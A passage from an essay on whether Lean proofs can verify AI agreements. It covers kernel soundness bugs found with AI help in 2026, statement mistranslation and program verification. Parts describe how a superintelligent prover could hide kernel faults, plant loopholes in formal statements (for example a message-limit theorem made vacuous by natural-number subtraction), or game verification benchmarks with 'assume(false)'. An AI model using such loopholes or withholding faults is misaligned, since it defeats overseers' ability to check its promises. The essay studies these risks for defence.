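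On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a missing check in the official kernel and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

Comparator would not have stopped this proof. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), nanoda did not have the official kernel's bug, but the version that checked the proof had an unrelated one, and the proof exploited both. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and its fix was a week old, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Another kernel, lean4lean, did have the official kernel's bug because it had copied that part of the design.

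Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but he could not rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested instead that models strong enough to find this kind of bug had only just become available. De Moura seems to have agreed that the timing was not a coincidence. "This is going to keep happening," he wrote in a comment that Openwall (2026) reproduces.

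Lean's next regular release, on 10 August, fixed three further soundness bugs and a possible fourth. One of the three could have misled people who used Comparator without a second kernel. In September the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean displaying a tiny, nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces this to a text-handling function outside the kernel. The company found the fault while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6. It affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1.

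Lean 4.34.0 then fixed three more flaws that had let Lean accept a false theorem. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three after using the company's internal models. Each requires deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from an untrusted source but not for people who check their own work.

One of the three was in a cache, where the kernel stores earlier results to save time. An OpenAI agent produced two different exploits for it, and nanoda catches both. Another was a missing check. Nanoda had the same fault as the official kernel and accepted the same false proof, but Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have it. The third was in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory for programs written in Lean, and an attack needed at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. It could not affect nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

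The release notes don't give the dates of Selsam's reports or mention whether Comparator would have caught the false proofs. Comparator replays proofs through the official kernel, so it probably would have accepted them unless its users had also run a second kernel.

None of the checkers was immune to all five of the faults that Hulin, Kumar and OpenAI found:

| Fault | Comparator alone | nanoda | lean4lean |
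|---|---|---|---|
| Hulin, 22 July | not affected | not stated | not stated |
| Kumar, 28 July | affected | not affected, but an older version had its own bug | affected |
| OpenAI, cache | probably affected | not affected | not stated |
| OpenAI, missing check | probably affected | affected | probably not affected |
| OpenAI, runtime | probably affected | not affected | possibly affected |

No further soundness bug in the official kernel seems to have become public since then. But less than three months have passed, and anyone who found one might have reasons to keep it secret.

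### What a second kernel adds

Current versions of nanoda and lean4lean together would probably have exposed every fault in the lower four rows. Running several kernels also takes little time. The official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and eink0rn, a kernel written in Haskell, can each check all of Mathlib, and their times in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* add up to about two hours.

How much protection this gives depends on how good the prover is at finding faults. Suppose each of three kernels has a one-in-ten chance of containing a fault that a given prover could find and use, and that these chances are independent. The chance that all three contain such a fault is then one in a thousand. If a much stronger prover had a nine-in-ten chance with each kernel, the chance for all three would be about 73%. A single proof would still have to exploit the faults in all three kernels at once,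 which is harder than exploiting each alone, but Kumar's proof did this with two.

The chances of a fault in each kernel are not independent either. Programmers who write a new kernel often study the official one, and lean4lean inherited a fault this way. Nanoda also shared a fault with the official kernel, which is more worrying because nanoda is a separate implementation in a different language, and two programmers can easily overlook the same rare case.

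Many more kernels are now available. In February 2026, Breitner's update in the Zulip Chat Archive listed five separate checkers. By November, Lean Kernel Arena's *Round in progress* included more than a dozen, in languages from C# to the typesetting language TeX. Some are experiments that could not replace the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes one that the AI agent Claude Code wrote by itself in a new language called Vow. It gave the right result on 200 of 247 test proofs, declined to give a result on most of the others, and ran out of time on Mathlib.

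AI systems can thus make a second kernel easy to produce, but this helps least in the most important case, when people don't trust the prover, because they shouldn't let that prover write the checker. A kernel written by a different AI system would be better, although two systems trained on the same code may make the same mistakes.

Very simple kernels would be easier for people to inspect, but the second and third premises are hard to satisfy together here. Breitner's deliberately naive kernel, mini, cannot handle Mathlib. Fast kernels can, because they store results and take other shortcuts, but each shortcut is another place where a fault can occur. One of the three faults that OpenAI's models found was in such a store of results. To check a long proof about a large AI system, people might have to rely on the more complicated kernels.

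They would have some advantages that the 2026 tests did not use. They could ask for the proof first and choose or write another kernel afterwards, so the prover could not study the code it had to fool. They could also refuse proofs in unusual forms. Ordinary Lean source could not have triggered Kumar's bug, because an earlier stage of the software would have caught the error. A rule allowing only plain source code, with no programs that run during compilation, would therefore have blocked that attack. The rule might exclude some honest proofs, but an honest prover could usually rewrite them.

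### Proving the kernel correct

A proof that a kernel follows Lean's rules would cover every possible input, including attacks that no person or model has thought to test. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes an attempt at such a proof for lean4lean, Mario Carneiro's kernel. The kernel is written in Lean, so people can state and prove theorems about its code in the same system. The project proved parts of the kernel correct and exposed a soundness bug, which has since been fixed.

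The parts without a proof are still vulnerable and need testing. Kumar's fault must have been in one of them, since a correctness proof for the faulty code would have failed. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, lean4lean also gave the wrong result on 7 of 247 test proofs, whereas the official kernel, which has no such correctness proof, got all of them right. lean4lean's mistakes included rejecting OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which is safer than accepting a false theorem.

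Even a complete proof would leave parts of the trusted base uncovered, such as arithmetic and the runtime, where OpenAI's models found the memory fault. Lean 4.34.0 no longer builds with old versions of GMP, a widely used library for calculating with large numbers, because bugs in those versions could lead Lean to accept false results. Using Lean to prove a Lean kernel correct is also somewhat circular, since a bug in the existing kernel could let a false correctness proof through. Checking that proof with several other kernels would reduce this risk.

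### Stronger models as testers and as adversaries

One can read the events of 2026 as good news. People using AI systems found a series of faults in a few months, and Lean's developers repaired them, in one case within an hour. A kernel is a small program with fixed rules, so there may well come a point when no serious faults are left to find. The developers also added more checks, some for problems that nobody had shown how to exploit.

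Past results also seem to remain valid. The official kernel in version 4.35.0, which includes all these fixes, still accepts Mathlib and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Formal proofs have an advantage over other kinds of evidence here, because when someone finds a flaw in the checker, people can fix it and rerun the old proofs in minutes.

In March a strong model found no bugs in the kernel, in July a newer one found a bug that required special access, and by September unreleased models had found three more. The models did not all search under the same conditions, and more people were looking by the summer, so we can't attribute the whole difference to ability. But the March result did not mean that the kernel was sound. Similarly, if no model available today can find a bug in a kernel, a superintelligent one still might.

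Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a response to the false Collatz disproof, points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. Switching from Lean to another system would therefore not remove the problem, though a proof that passed in two quite different systems would be harder to fake.

Hulin, Kumar and OpenAI's researchers made their findings public, whereas a prover trying to escape an agreement would keep a fault secret until it needed one. People were bound to be suspicious of a sudden disproof of the Collatz conjecture, yet they still took three days to find the error. They would be less suspicious of a false proof that an AI system will keep its promise, because it would confirm what they hoped.

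Testing by AI systems gives the most assurance when the testers are at least as capable as the prover. In the treaty case, they would by definition be weaker than the superintelligent prover, unless people asked that system itself to look for faults and trusted its report. A finished proof of the kernel's correctness would help more here than any number of tests. People could check the proof before they faced the stronger system, using provers they had less reason to fear, and a correct proof would hold however capable the next prover was. The most promising remaining targets for attack would then be the runtime and the hardware.

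## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Even a bug-free kernel cannot check the fourth premise, that the formal statement says what its human readers meant. Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026) write in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, an introduction to Lean for control engineers, that "the kernel only checks proofs, not statements".

When a person or an AI system translates a mathematical text into Lean, the translation can change the statement, its definitions, or the argument. If the statement or its definitions change, the kernel accepts a different theorem. The theorem stays the same if only the argument changes, but the Lean proof then does not support the written proof. An agreement would depend mainly on the statement and its definitions, whereas the best-known complaint about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof concerns the argument.

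### Subtraction that stops at zero

Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no negative numbers. Every subtraction still needs a result, so Lean returns 0 whenever the true answer would be negative. In the natural numbers, 3 − 5 is 0. Lean accepts both of these theorems:

```lean
theorem nat_version (n : Nat) : n - (n + 1) = 0 := by omega

theorem int_version (n : Int) : n - (n + 1) = -1 := by omega
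```

The tactic `omega` proves simple facts about whole numbers. The left sides of the two theorems differ only in whether n is a natural number or an integer, but the result is 0 for natural numbers and −1 for integers. Someone who meant integers but wrote `Nat` would get a valid proof of a claim that is false in the sense they intended.

Division by zero also gives 0 in Lean, and so does the square root of −1. Such conventions sometimes work against the prover. Mejari and colleagues consider a device whose output is y = φθ, where φ is a known input and θ is an unknown number to be estimated. The obvious estimate is y/φ. If φ is 0, Lean calculates 0/0 = 0 whatever θ is, so the theorem that the estimate is exact is false without the assumption that φ is not 0. The author discovers the missing assumption because the theorem can't be proved without it, whereas the subtraction convention can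 make a careless statement easy to prove, so the author may never notice the mistake.

Mistakes in definitions are harder to notice because the theorem can look right. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a combinatorics problem about the smallest period of a repeating sequence. The Lean version required that no smaller number be a period. But zero counted as a period, since shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged, so no sequence could meet the requirement. The theorem applied only to sequences that met the requirement, so it would have been true whatever it concluded. Translations also lose content. Another Lean version asked for a proof of an inequality but left out the original problem's request for the cases in which the two sides are equal.

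### How often translations go wrong

Error rates depend on the material and the translator. The model that translated AlphaProof's training problems got 60% of a representative set of Olympiad problems right on its first attempt, according to Hubert and colleagues. It got 81.3% right in algebra and 76.9% in number theory, so it must have done much worse on the rest. That was accurate enough for training. Newer models probably translate better, but anyone who needed one particular statement translated correctly would want much higher accuracy than this.

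Published benchmark statements contain mistakes too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, covering about 10,000 problems. The checks produced 4,833 warnings and, in 398 cases, a machine-checkable certificate of a serious fault, such as a counterexample to the theorem or a proof that its assumptions contradict each other. The versions overlap and some warnings are false alarms, so these counts don't give an error rate. The faults can raise or lower a prover's score, because a theorem with contradictory assumptions is easy to prove and a false one is impossible to prove.

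Conjectures about integer sequences should be easier to translate. As Adamczewski points out, they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, whereas other fields need long chains of definitions. Even so, five defective statements came to light when Comparator rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's results, about 3% of the 147 conjectures the model had apparently resolved. Adamczewski thinks the collection probably contains other misformalisations.

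More encouragingly, Adamczewski reports that reviewers found no misformalisations in the 44 conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus proved. If these were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 7%. But conjectures that a prover has managed to prove are likely to contain more mistakes than usual, so finding none is stronger evidence than it would be in a random sample.

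Some of the trouble with the Erdős problems came from their English wording. Problems 125 and 741 ask about the "density" of a set, roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it. This share may never settle as one counts further, in which case the set has no natural density. But it always has a lower and an upper density, the lowest and highest levels that the share keeps returning to. Tsoukalas and colleagues first obtained proofs that used natural density. The wording was then changed to "lower density" in problem 125 and "upper density" in the first part of problem 741, and the system solved the corrected versions too.

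A similar thing happened with a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, which asks whether two collections of functions are the same. AlphaProof Nexus solved it for real-valued functions, but Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The team found a possible counterexample numerically and wrote a new formal statement, and the system proved the counterexample correct. The mistake did no lasting harm because the team could ask Green what he meant.

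In the worst reported case, Meta announced in spring 2026 that its AI system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users' reactions. Meta's paper reported a 56% success rate for one of the books, but Jack McCarthy could not find a single accurate statement in that book's translation. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the system had proved exactly the results already in Mathlib. Meta had used mostly other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

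### The Navier–Stokes mismatch

OpenAI described the Lean code for its Navier–Stokes result as a formalisation of the results in its paper. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that the Lean proof follows a different argument in places. They conclude that the Lean proof cannot guarantee that the paper's proof is correct.

They introduce the problem with a school exercise, proving that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0 this product is −1, but the original expression is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), a square multiplied by a number that can't be negative for these values of x. They gave GPT-6 Astra the wrong proof and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The model used the correct factorisation instead,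 so Lean's acceptance of the result did not confirm the original proof.

In another test, the model replaced the original proof even though it was correct. The task was to show that tr(A²), the sum of the diagonal entries of A², is never negative for a symmetric matrix A of real numbers. The original proof first changes coordinates to make A diagonal. The model's Lean proof skips this step because tr(A²) is the sum of all the products aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ, and symmetry makes each product a square.

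One mismatch between the paper and the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof is in how many derivatives a bound requires. The paper has to undo a differentiation. F is a smooth function on a torus (a square with opposite edges joined), and N takes the derivative in a fixed direction. N⁻¹F is the function with average zero whose derivative in that direction is F. The paper claims that a bound on the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 gives a bound on those of N⁻¹F up to order m. The Lean version needs a bound on the derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

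Both numbers come from counting powers. One can write F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k:

1. If the derivatives of F are bounded up to order m + 4, a wave of frequency k has a size of at most about 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴.
2. Undoing N multiplies this by at most about |k|, which leaves 1/|k|ᵐ⁺³.
3. Taking m derivatives multiplies it by |k|ᵐ, which leaves 1/|k|³.
4. In two dimensions the sum of 1/|k|³ over all the frequencies is finite, since any power above 2 is enough. This gives the bound.

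The Lean proof sums 1/|k|⁴ instead, so it needs one more derivative at the start. The same extra derivative appears in several related lemmas. It evidently caused no problem, since F has derivatives of every order and Lean accepted the final theorem. The power count suggests that the paper's stronger bound is correct, but Lean has not checked it.

Another mismatch occurs in a step which shows that two solutions to the same fluid problem must be identical. Let w be the difference between their velocities. The proof looks at a region of radius about R and needs to control a term that involves the difference between the two pressures. The paper's bound on this term is

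(C/R) · [(B + 1)√B + R^(−3/4) · B^(3/4)],

whereas the Lean bound is

C · [(√B + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) · B^(3/4)].

Here B measures the size of w in the region, A measures the size of w's gradient, and C does not depend on R. The last terms are the same once the paper's factor of 1/R is multiplied in, but A appears only in the Lean bound. The paper has an inequality that limits B in terms of A, but deriving the paper's bound from Lean's would require one that limits A in terms of B.

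The proofs of these bounds also differ. The paper relies on a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof uses a simpler fact about the same operators and a Sobolev inequality, which limits the size of a function in terms of its gradient. This is how A gets into the bound. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment in the time interval, while the paper's holds at almost every moment.

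Mismatches like these take longer to confirm than to find. GPT-6 Astra reported each of them after about three minutes, but Bastounis and colleagues describe the manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming. They have not examined OpenAI's Euler proof as carefully, though they think substantial mismatches there are very likely. Such mismatches arise because an AI system that has to keep revising a Lean proof until the kernel accepts it has no reason to stay close to the written argument. If that argument is wrong, the system has to depart from it to get a proof accepted.

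Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the paper's proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is true. The mismatch is therefore harmless for someone who only needs to know whether the theorem holds, but it is a problem for mathematicians who want to learn from the paper, which still needs ordinary review. In November 2026, Mejari and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet independently reviewed OpenAI's result. The same kind of mismatch could also mislead people who rely on an English explanation of a proof about an AI system to judge whether the proof would still hold if the system changed.

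### Why no translator can be right every time

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general result, which they summarise by saying that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. The result builds on the halting problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop, which no program can do in every case.

Their example is an imaginary textbook passage about a polynomial equation that involves a number n and several unknowns. The passage defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and expands (r + 1)² as r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, there is no such N and the passage is meaningless, so a faithful translator should refuse to translate it.

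Lean may accept a translation anyway. Suppose the equation is x + y − n = 0. It has the solution x = n, y = 0 for every n, so N doesn't exist. But the function in Lean's library that finds the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. With this function, N is 0, r is 1, and Lean accepts the proof.

To be right every time, a translator would have to determine whether N exists for any equation of this kind. For every computer program, mathematicians can construct an equation with at most nine unknowns that has a solution for n exactly when the program stops on input n. N then exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Even a device that solved the halting problem could not always determine whether such an input exists. It could test the inputs one at a time and would eventually find one if it existed, but otherwise the search would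 never end. Bastounis and colleagues use more complicated definitions to construct even harder problems, with no limit on the difficulty.

This is a worst-case result, so a translator could still be right about every text that people care about. It also applies to human translators. The example works only because the translator has to settle a hard mathematical question before writing anything. A careful person would either put the doubtful assumption into the theorem, which would then begin "if there is a smallest such n", or require a separate proof that N exists. Unlike people translating a textbook, people writing an agreement can also choose definitions that are easy to check. Bastounis and colleagues promise further articles on how to design trustworthy translators, so they don't seem to think the theorem rules such translators out.

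### Ways to review a statement

The most direct method is for people to write the main statement themselves, or at least read it closely. Mejari and colleagues recommend writing the theorem in Lean first, with `sorry` in place of a proof, and comparing it with the original symbol by symbol. This works best when experts have already reviewed the definitions, as they had for the Riemann hypothesis.

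Formalisation can also reveal mistakes in the original, so a difference between the Lean version and the English one is not always the translator's mistake. Mejari and colleagues used Lean to examine a lemma from a standard textbook by Lennart Ljung, about how to recover random noise from a signal. Suppose the signal at each moment is the current noise minus half the previous noise. If the noise halves from each moment to the next, the signal is always zero, and the textbook's formula gives zero instead of the noise. Such noise has probability zero under the book's assumptions, so the lemma is true with probability one, but its wording suggests that it is true in every case. Mejari and colleagues noticed this because Lean requires a justification for changing the order of an infinite sum.

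Another method is to test a statement on cases where people know the answer, as Tsoukalas and colleagues did with the opening terms of each sequence. For a promise about an AI system, the most useful tests would include behaviour that clearly breaks the promise, because a formal statement that still holds for that behaviour is wrong. People should also ask for a proof that the assumptions can all be true together, which would have exposed the problem about periods. But tests only cover the cases someone thought of, and the first few terms of a sequence would not have shown which kind of density Erdős meant.

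Software can find some common mistakes without understanding what the theorem is about. The checks by Ammanamanchi and colleagues look for subtractions of natural numbers, for example, and issue a warning if they can't prove that the result is never negative. They can't detect a missing assumption or the wrong kind of density, because a theorem with either fault may still make sense.

Two groups could also translate the same promise into Lean separately, and a prover could then try to prove the two versions equivalent. The kernel would check the result, so nobody would have to trust the prover. Proving equivalence can take real work even when the versions mean the same thing. The ProofNet benchmark, for example, has had two definitions of a "perfect set" that mathematicians treat as interchangeable on paper, but in Lean someone has to prove them equivalent before substituting one for the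 other. A failed attempt would show people where to look, but even a proof of equivalence would not help if both groups had misunderstood the promise in the same way.

An easier check is to have an AI system translate the Lean back into English. Bastounis and colleagues object that this second translation can also be unfaithful, and that someone still has to compare it with the original. They are right that the check guarantees nothing, especially for a long proof. It may still be worth doing for a single statement, because a mistake in the Lean would go unnoticed only if the second translation happened to hide it.

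### When the drafter gains from a loophole

Most of these mistakes were accidents. An agreement would be different if the AI system that was bound by it also wrote the formal statement. Suppose that the system promises to send no more than a certain number of messages. It might express this as the claim that its remaining allowance is never negative:

```lean
theorem within_limit (limit sent : Nat) : limit - sent ≥ 0 := by omega
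```

Lean accepts this theorem, but it is true however many messages the system sends, because Lean's subtraction of natural numbers never gives a negative result. The correct version is `sent ≤ limit`, and proving it requires knowing something about the system.

This can happen even if the drafter is honest. An AI system that writes many versions of a promise and keeps whichever one it can prove will tend to select weak ones. Suppose 20 out of 200 drafts have a loophole, and the prover can prove all of those but only one in 20 of the other 180. It then proves 20 faulty drafts and 9 faithful ones, so more than two-thirds of the proved promises are faulty, even though 90% of the drafts were faithful. The clean review of AlphaProof Nexus's 44 conjectures suggests that simple subject matter and good tests can keep this effect small. But the people who chose those tests did not face a drafter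 that was trying to pass them.

A drafter trying to create a loophole would choose a statement that passes every test people are likely to try but fails in some rare situation the drafter could later bring about. Testing is good at finding careless mistakes, which tend to affect ordinary cases, but much worse at finding faults deliberately placed where nobody will look. AI reviewers of Meta's textbooks missed mistakes that Lean users found quickly, even though nobody had tried to hide them, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on AI reviewers.

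The obvious precaution is for people to write the statement, perhaps with help from a different AI system, and finalize it before the prover begins. Comparator can then check that the prover has proved exactly that statement. People could also reject any definition the prover supplied, and pay outsiders to look for behaviour that satisfies the statement but breaks the promise it was meant to express.

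These precautions prevent a superintelligent system from planting a loophole. But the system could still find one that people had left in by accident and prove the statement exactly as written, without reporting the loophole. A bug in the kernel is the same for every proof, and many people are looking for it. But a new agreement would have its own statement, and the party best able to find faults in that statement would also gain the most from not reporting them.

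## Machine-written proofs about programs

An agreement term is a promise about what a system will do, so a proof about how a program behaves is much closer to what people would need than a proof about prime numbers. The same provers can work on both, since Lean is also a programming language and its theorems can be about any program written in or translated into it.

### How to prove a program correct

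Theorems about programs often take the form {P} C {Q}, known as a Hoare triple, as *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) explains. C is the program, P is the condition assumed to hold when it starts, and Q is the condition that must hold when it finishes. For instance, if C divides x by y, P might be that y is not zero, and Q might be that the result times y equals x.

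When a program has no loops, a proof can follow it one instruction at a time. A loop may run any number of times, so the proof needs an invariant, a condition that holds before the first pass and that every pass preserves. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, give an example from a 67-line program in the language Rust. Its first loop goes through a list of numbers and copies those at even positions (counting from 0) into one new list and those at odd positions into another. The invariant is that after i numbers the "even" list has (i + 1)/2 items and the "odd" list has i/2, both rounded down. Proving it creates several proof obligations, smaller theorems that together give the result:

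1. At the start i is 0. Both formulas give 0, and both lists are empty.
2. If i is even, the next number goes into the "even" list. Raising i by one adds one to (i + 1)/2, rounded down, and leaves i/2 as it was. If i is odd, the reverse happens.
3. The loop stops when i reaches n, the length of the original list, so the new lists end with (n + 1)/2 and n/2 items.
4. The loop does stop, because n − i falls by one on each pass.

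The program's last loop takes numbers from the two lists in turn and would crash if either list ran out early. The invariant shows that this can't happen. Software can generate many of these proof obligations automatically, but someone still has to find the invariants, which is often the hard part.

An AI system wrote a 336-line proof of a theorem about a program with six loops. The program is meant to sort the numbers at even positions in ascending order and the others in descending order. The theorem establishes only that the program finishes without an error and that its output is as long as its input, so it would also hold for a program that returned its input unchanged.

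### A sorting program that returns nothing

An ordinary sorting program shows how easily a specification can leave something out. The obvious requirement is that the output is sorted, and this program meets it:

```lean
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The theorem requires every item to be less than or equal to all later ones. The program discards its input and returns an empty list, which satisfies the theorem because it has no items out of order. To exclude this, the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, which in Lean is `(sort xs).Perm xs`. `Perm` means that one list is a rearrangement of the other, so each item must appear the same number of times in both. If the specification only required every number in one list to appear somewhere in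 the other, a program could turn 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2.

Together the two conditions determine the output completely, but they don't limit how long the program takes. It could try every possible order until it found a sorted one, and 20 different items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. *P³* (2026) reports that AI agents sometimes meet a benchmark's specifications with exponential-time programs of this kind, because nothing in the specifications rules them out. Security has similar gaps. An encryption program can compute the right output every time and still leak its secret key through small differences in its running time, as de Moura (2026) points out in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*

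De Moura also suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. For sorting, this could be a program that tries every order of the list until it finds a sorted one. Such a program is too slow to use in practice but hard to get wrong, and a prover can show that a fast program always gives the same output. De Moura goes too far when he writes that a proof "cannot be gamed". A proof covers every input, but if the specification only requires sorted output, a program that always returns an empty list can still be proved correct.

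### What these proofs used to cost

Before AI systems could help, people proved few large programs correct because it took so much work. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core of the system). Its developers spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the code, according to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C. They proved that the code does what its specification requires. Later proofs covered security, including limits on how information can flow between programs running on the kernel. As recently as March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* showed language models failing to prove a representative seL4 theorem, even after several rounds of error messages.

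The other standard example is CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine instructions. In 2011 researchers tested it with a tool called Csmith and found bugs in its front end, which had no proof, but none in the optimisation stages that had been proved correct (kirancodes.me, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*).

### Benchmarks for verified code

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested whether language models could do this work. Max Tegmark, whose case for provably safe AI depends on such an ability, is one of the paper's authors. The models received formal specifications and had to write both the program and its proof. The 12,504 specifications came from older benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical software, and language models had translated many of them from one language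 to another. Success depended heavily on the language:

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus, for Rust programs | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

Dafny and Verus pass proof obligations to an automatic solver, so a model mainly has to supply invariants and hints. In Lean, it has to write the tactics itself. Bursuc and colleagues think the low Lean score also reflects training on mathematics rather than code. But relying on a solver means people have to trust more software. Dafny's trusted base is "vast", according to a talk by Lean's developers, so accepting a successful check in Dafny, where the scores were highest, requires far more trust than in Lean.

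Bursuc and colleagues also had to guard against cheating. A model could insert `assume(false)`, from which anything follows, or weaken the specification until any program satisfied it. Scripts caught these tricks, but not specifications that were bad from the start. The researchers inspected a random sample of successes by hand and judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. The models had solved the tasks as written, but nearly a quarter of the sampled proofs didn't address the intended task.

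On DafnyBench, an older and easier test, the best model's score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that DafnyBench only requires a model to restore missing invariants and hints to existing programs.

Scores in Lean then rose quickly. VERINA and CLEVER, two smaller Lean benchmarks from 2025, test every stage, including writing the formal specification from an English description. Ganguly and colleagues compare results for the last stage, which is proving a given statement about a given program. Their prover, EasyProver, uses Claude Fable 5 with no extra training. Its agents can delegate parts of a proof to other agents, and the hardest proofs involved more than 300 agents.

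| Benchmark | Tasks | Best general model in other 2026 studies | EasyProver, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 189 | 19.6% | 100% |
| CLEVER | 161 | 23.6% | 79% of the 143 tasks it could run |
| AlgoVeri | 77 | 18.2% | 100% |
| NTP4VC | 600 | 1.7% | 99.5% |

AlgoVeri covers classical algorithms, and NTP4VC consists of proof obligations from industrial software. Ganguly and colleagues didn't test Claude Fable 5 without the system around it, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the newer model.

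EasyProver's scores count disproofs as well as proofs, and some benchmark statements are false. It disproved nine statements on NTP4VC. In an earlier test on VERINA, Harmonic's prover Aristotle proved 160 statements and disproved 23, so in about one task in eight the program didn't meet its specification. In ordinary software development, a disproof is often more useful than a proof because it reveals a bug in the program or a mistake in the specification.

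AI systems had solved nearly all the problems in these benchmarks, so Ganguly and colleagues built a harder one called AEGIS. One AI agent writes Rust solutions to programming exercises, a tool called Aeneas translates them into Lean, and another agent writes theorems about the translated programs. The translation preserves details that a mathematician would leave out. For example, Rust's integers have a fixed size, so a proof has to show that no addition produces a number too large to store.

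EasyProver proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 AEGIS theorems, or 52.7%, with half an hour for each. Its success rate was 84.1% for theorems about edge cases but only 31.0% for explicit contracts, which set out what a program requires and guarantees. It disproved none, so the 943 it left unresolved may include false statements as well as hard ones. One unresolved theorem concerns a 66-line version of merge sort, a textbook sorting method. The theorem states only that the program always finishes without an error, but the program has eight loops whose bounds depend on one another.

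### The conversion of zlib

Most benchmark programs are short exercises. A better-known test on real software was an experiment by Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean. With little human guidance, Claude converted zlib, a compression library that countless programs use, from C to Lean. De Moura describes four steps. Claude wrote a readable version in Lean, checked that it passed zlib's existing tests, and then stated and proved theorems about it. The fourth step, a faster version with a proof that it matches the readable one, was still in progress when he wrote in February 2026. In simplified notation, the main theorem was:

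decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The theorem guarantees that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing the result returns the original. Claude added the size limit only because the proof needed some bound on the number of steps, and this one was large enough. A later version, which Lean's developers present in their talk, lets the user choose the maximum output size instead.

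The theorem is valuable, but a compressor and a decompressor that both left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. It doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller or to be in a format that other programs can read. Only the ordinary tests check compatibility with the original zlib. The theorem also covers only data that the library's own compressor produced, so it guarantees nothing about a file an attacker built by hand.

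### Two faults outside the proofs

Kirancodes.me describes an attempt to find such a file by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to see whether it misbehaves. The author removed the theorems and documentation from the Lean library so the AI agent doing the testing wouldn't learn of the proofs and give up early. The agent, a version of Claude, ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, tested the code more than 105 million times, and found two faults.

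One was in the part of the library that opens ZIP archives, for which nobody had written a specification or proof. That code took the size of the contents from the file's header without checking it. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard `unzip` program avoids this by comparing the size in the header with the actual size of the file.

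The other fault was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory, but it calculates this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which returns to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum comes out as 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes for a read that may be far larger, and the extra data can overwrite other memory. A 156-byte file was again enough to trigger the fault, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. A fix was pending in April 2026. No theorem about the Lean code could have exposed the fault, because the runtime is part of the trusted base.

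The fuzzers found no memory errors in the library's own Lean code. Lean's design prevents many such errors even in programs without proofs, so this result is weaker evidence about the theorems than it may seem. The fuzzers also tested mainly for crashes and memory errors, whereas the main theorem is about recovering the original data.

The archive code is the more worrying example for an agreement because it was in the same library, and users might easily have assumed the proofs covered it. A system trying to break a promise without contradicting its proof would look for parts like this. People would need a theorem covering everything the system can do, including how it handles hostile input, not just theorems about its best-understood parts.

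### Cryptography, operating systems and protocols

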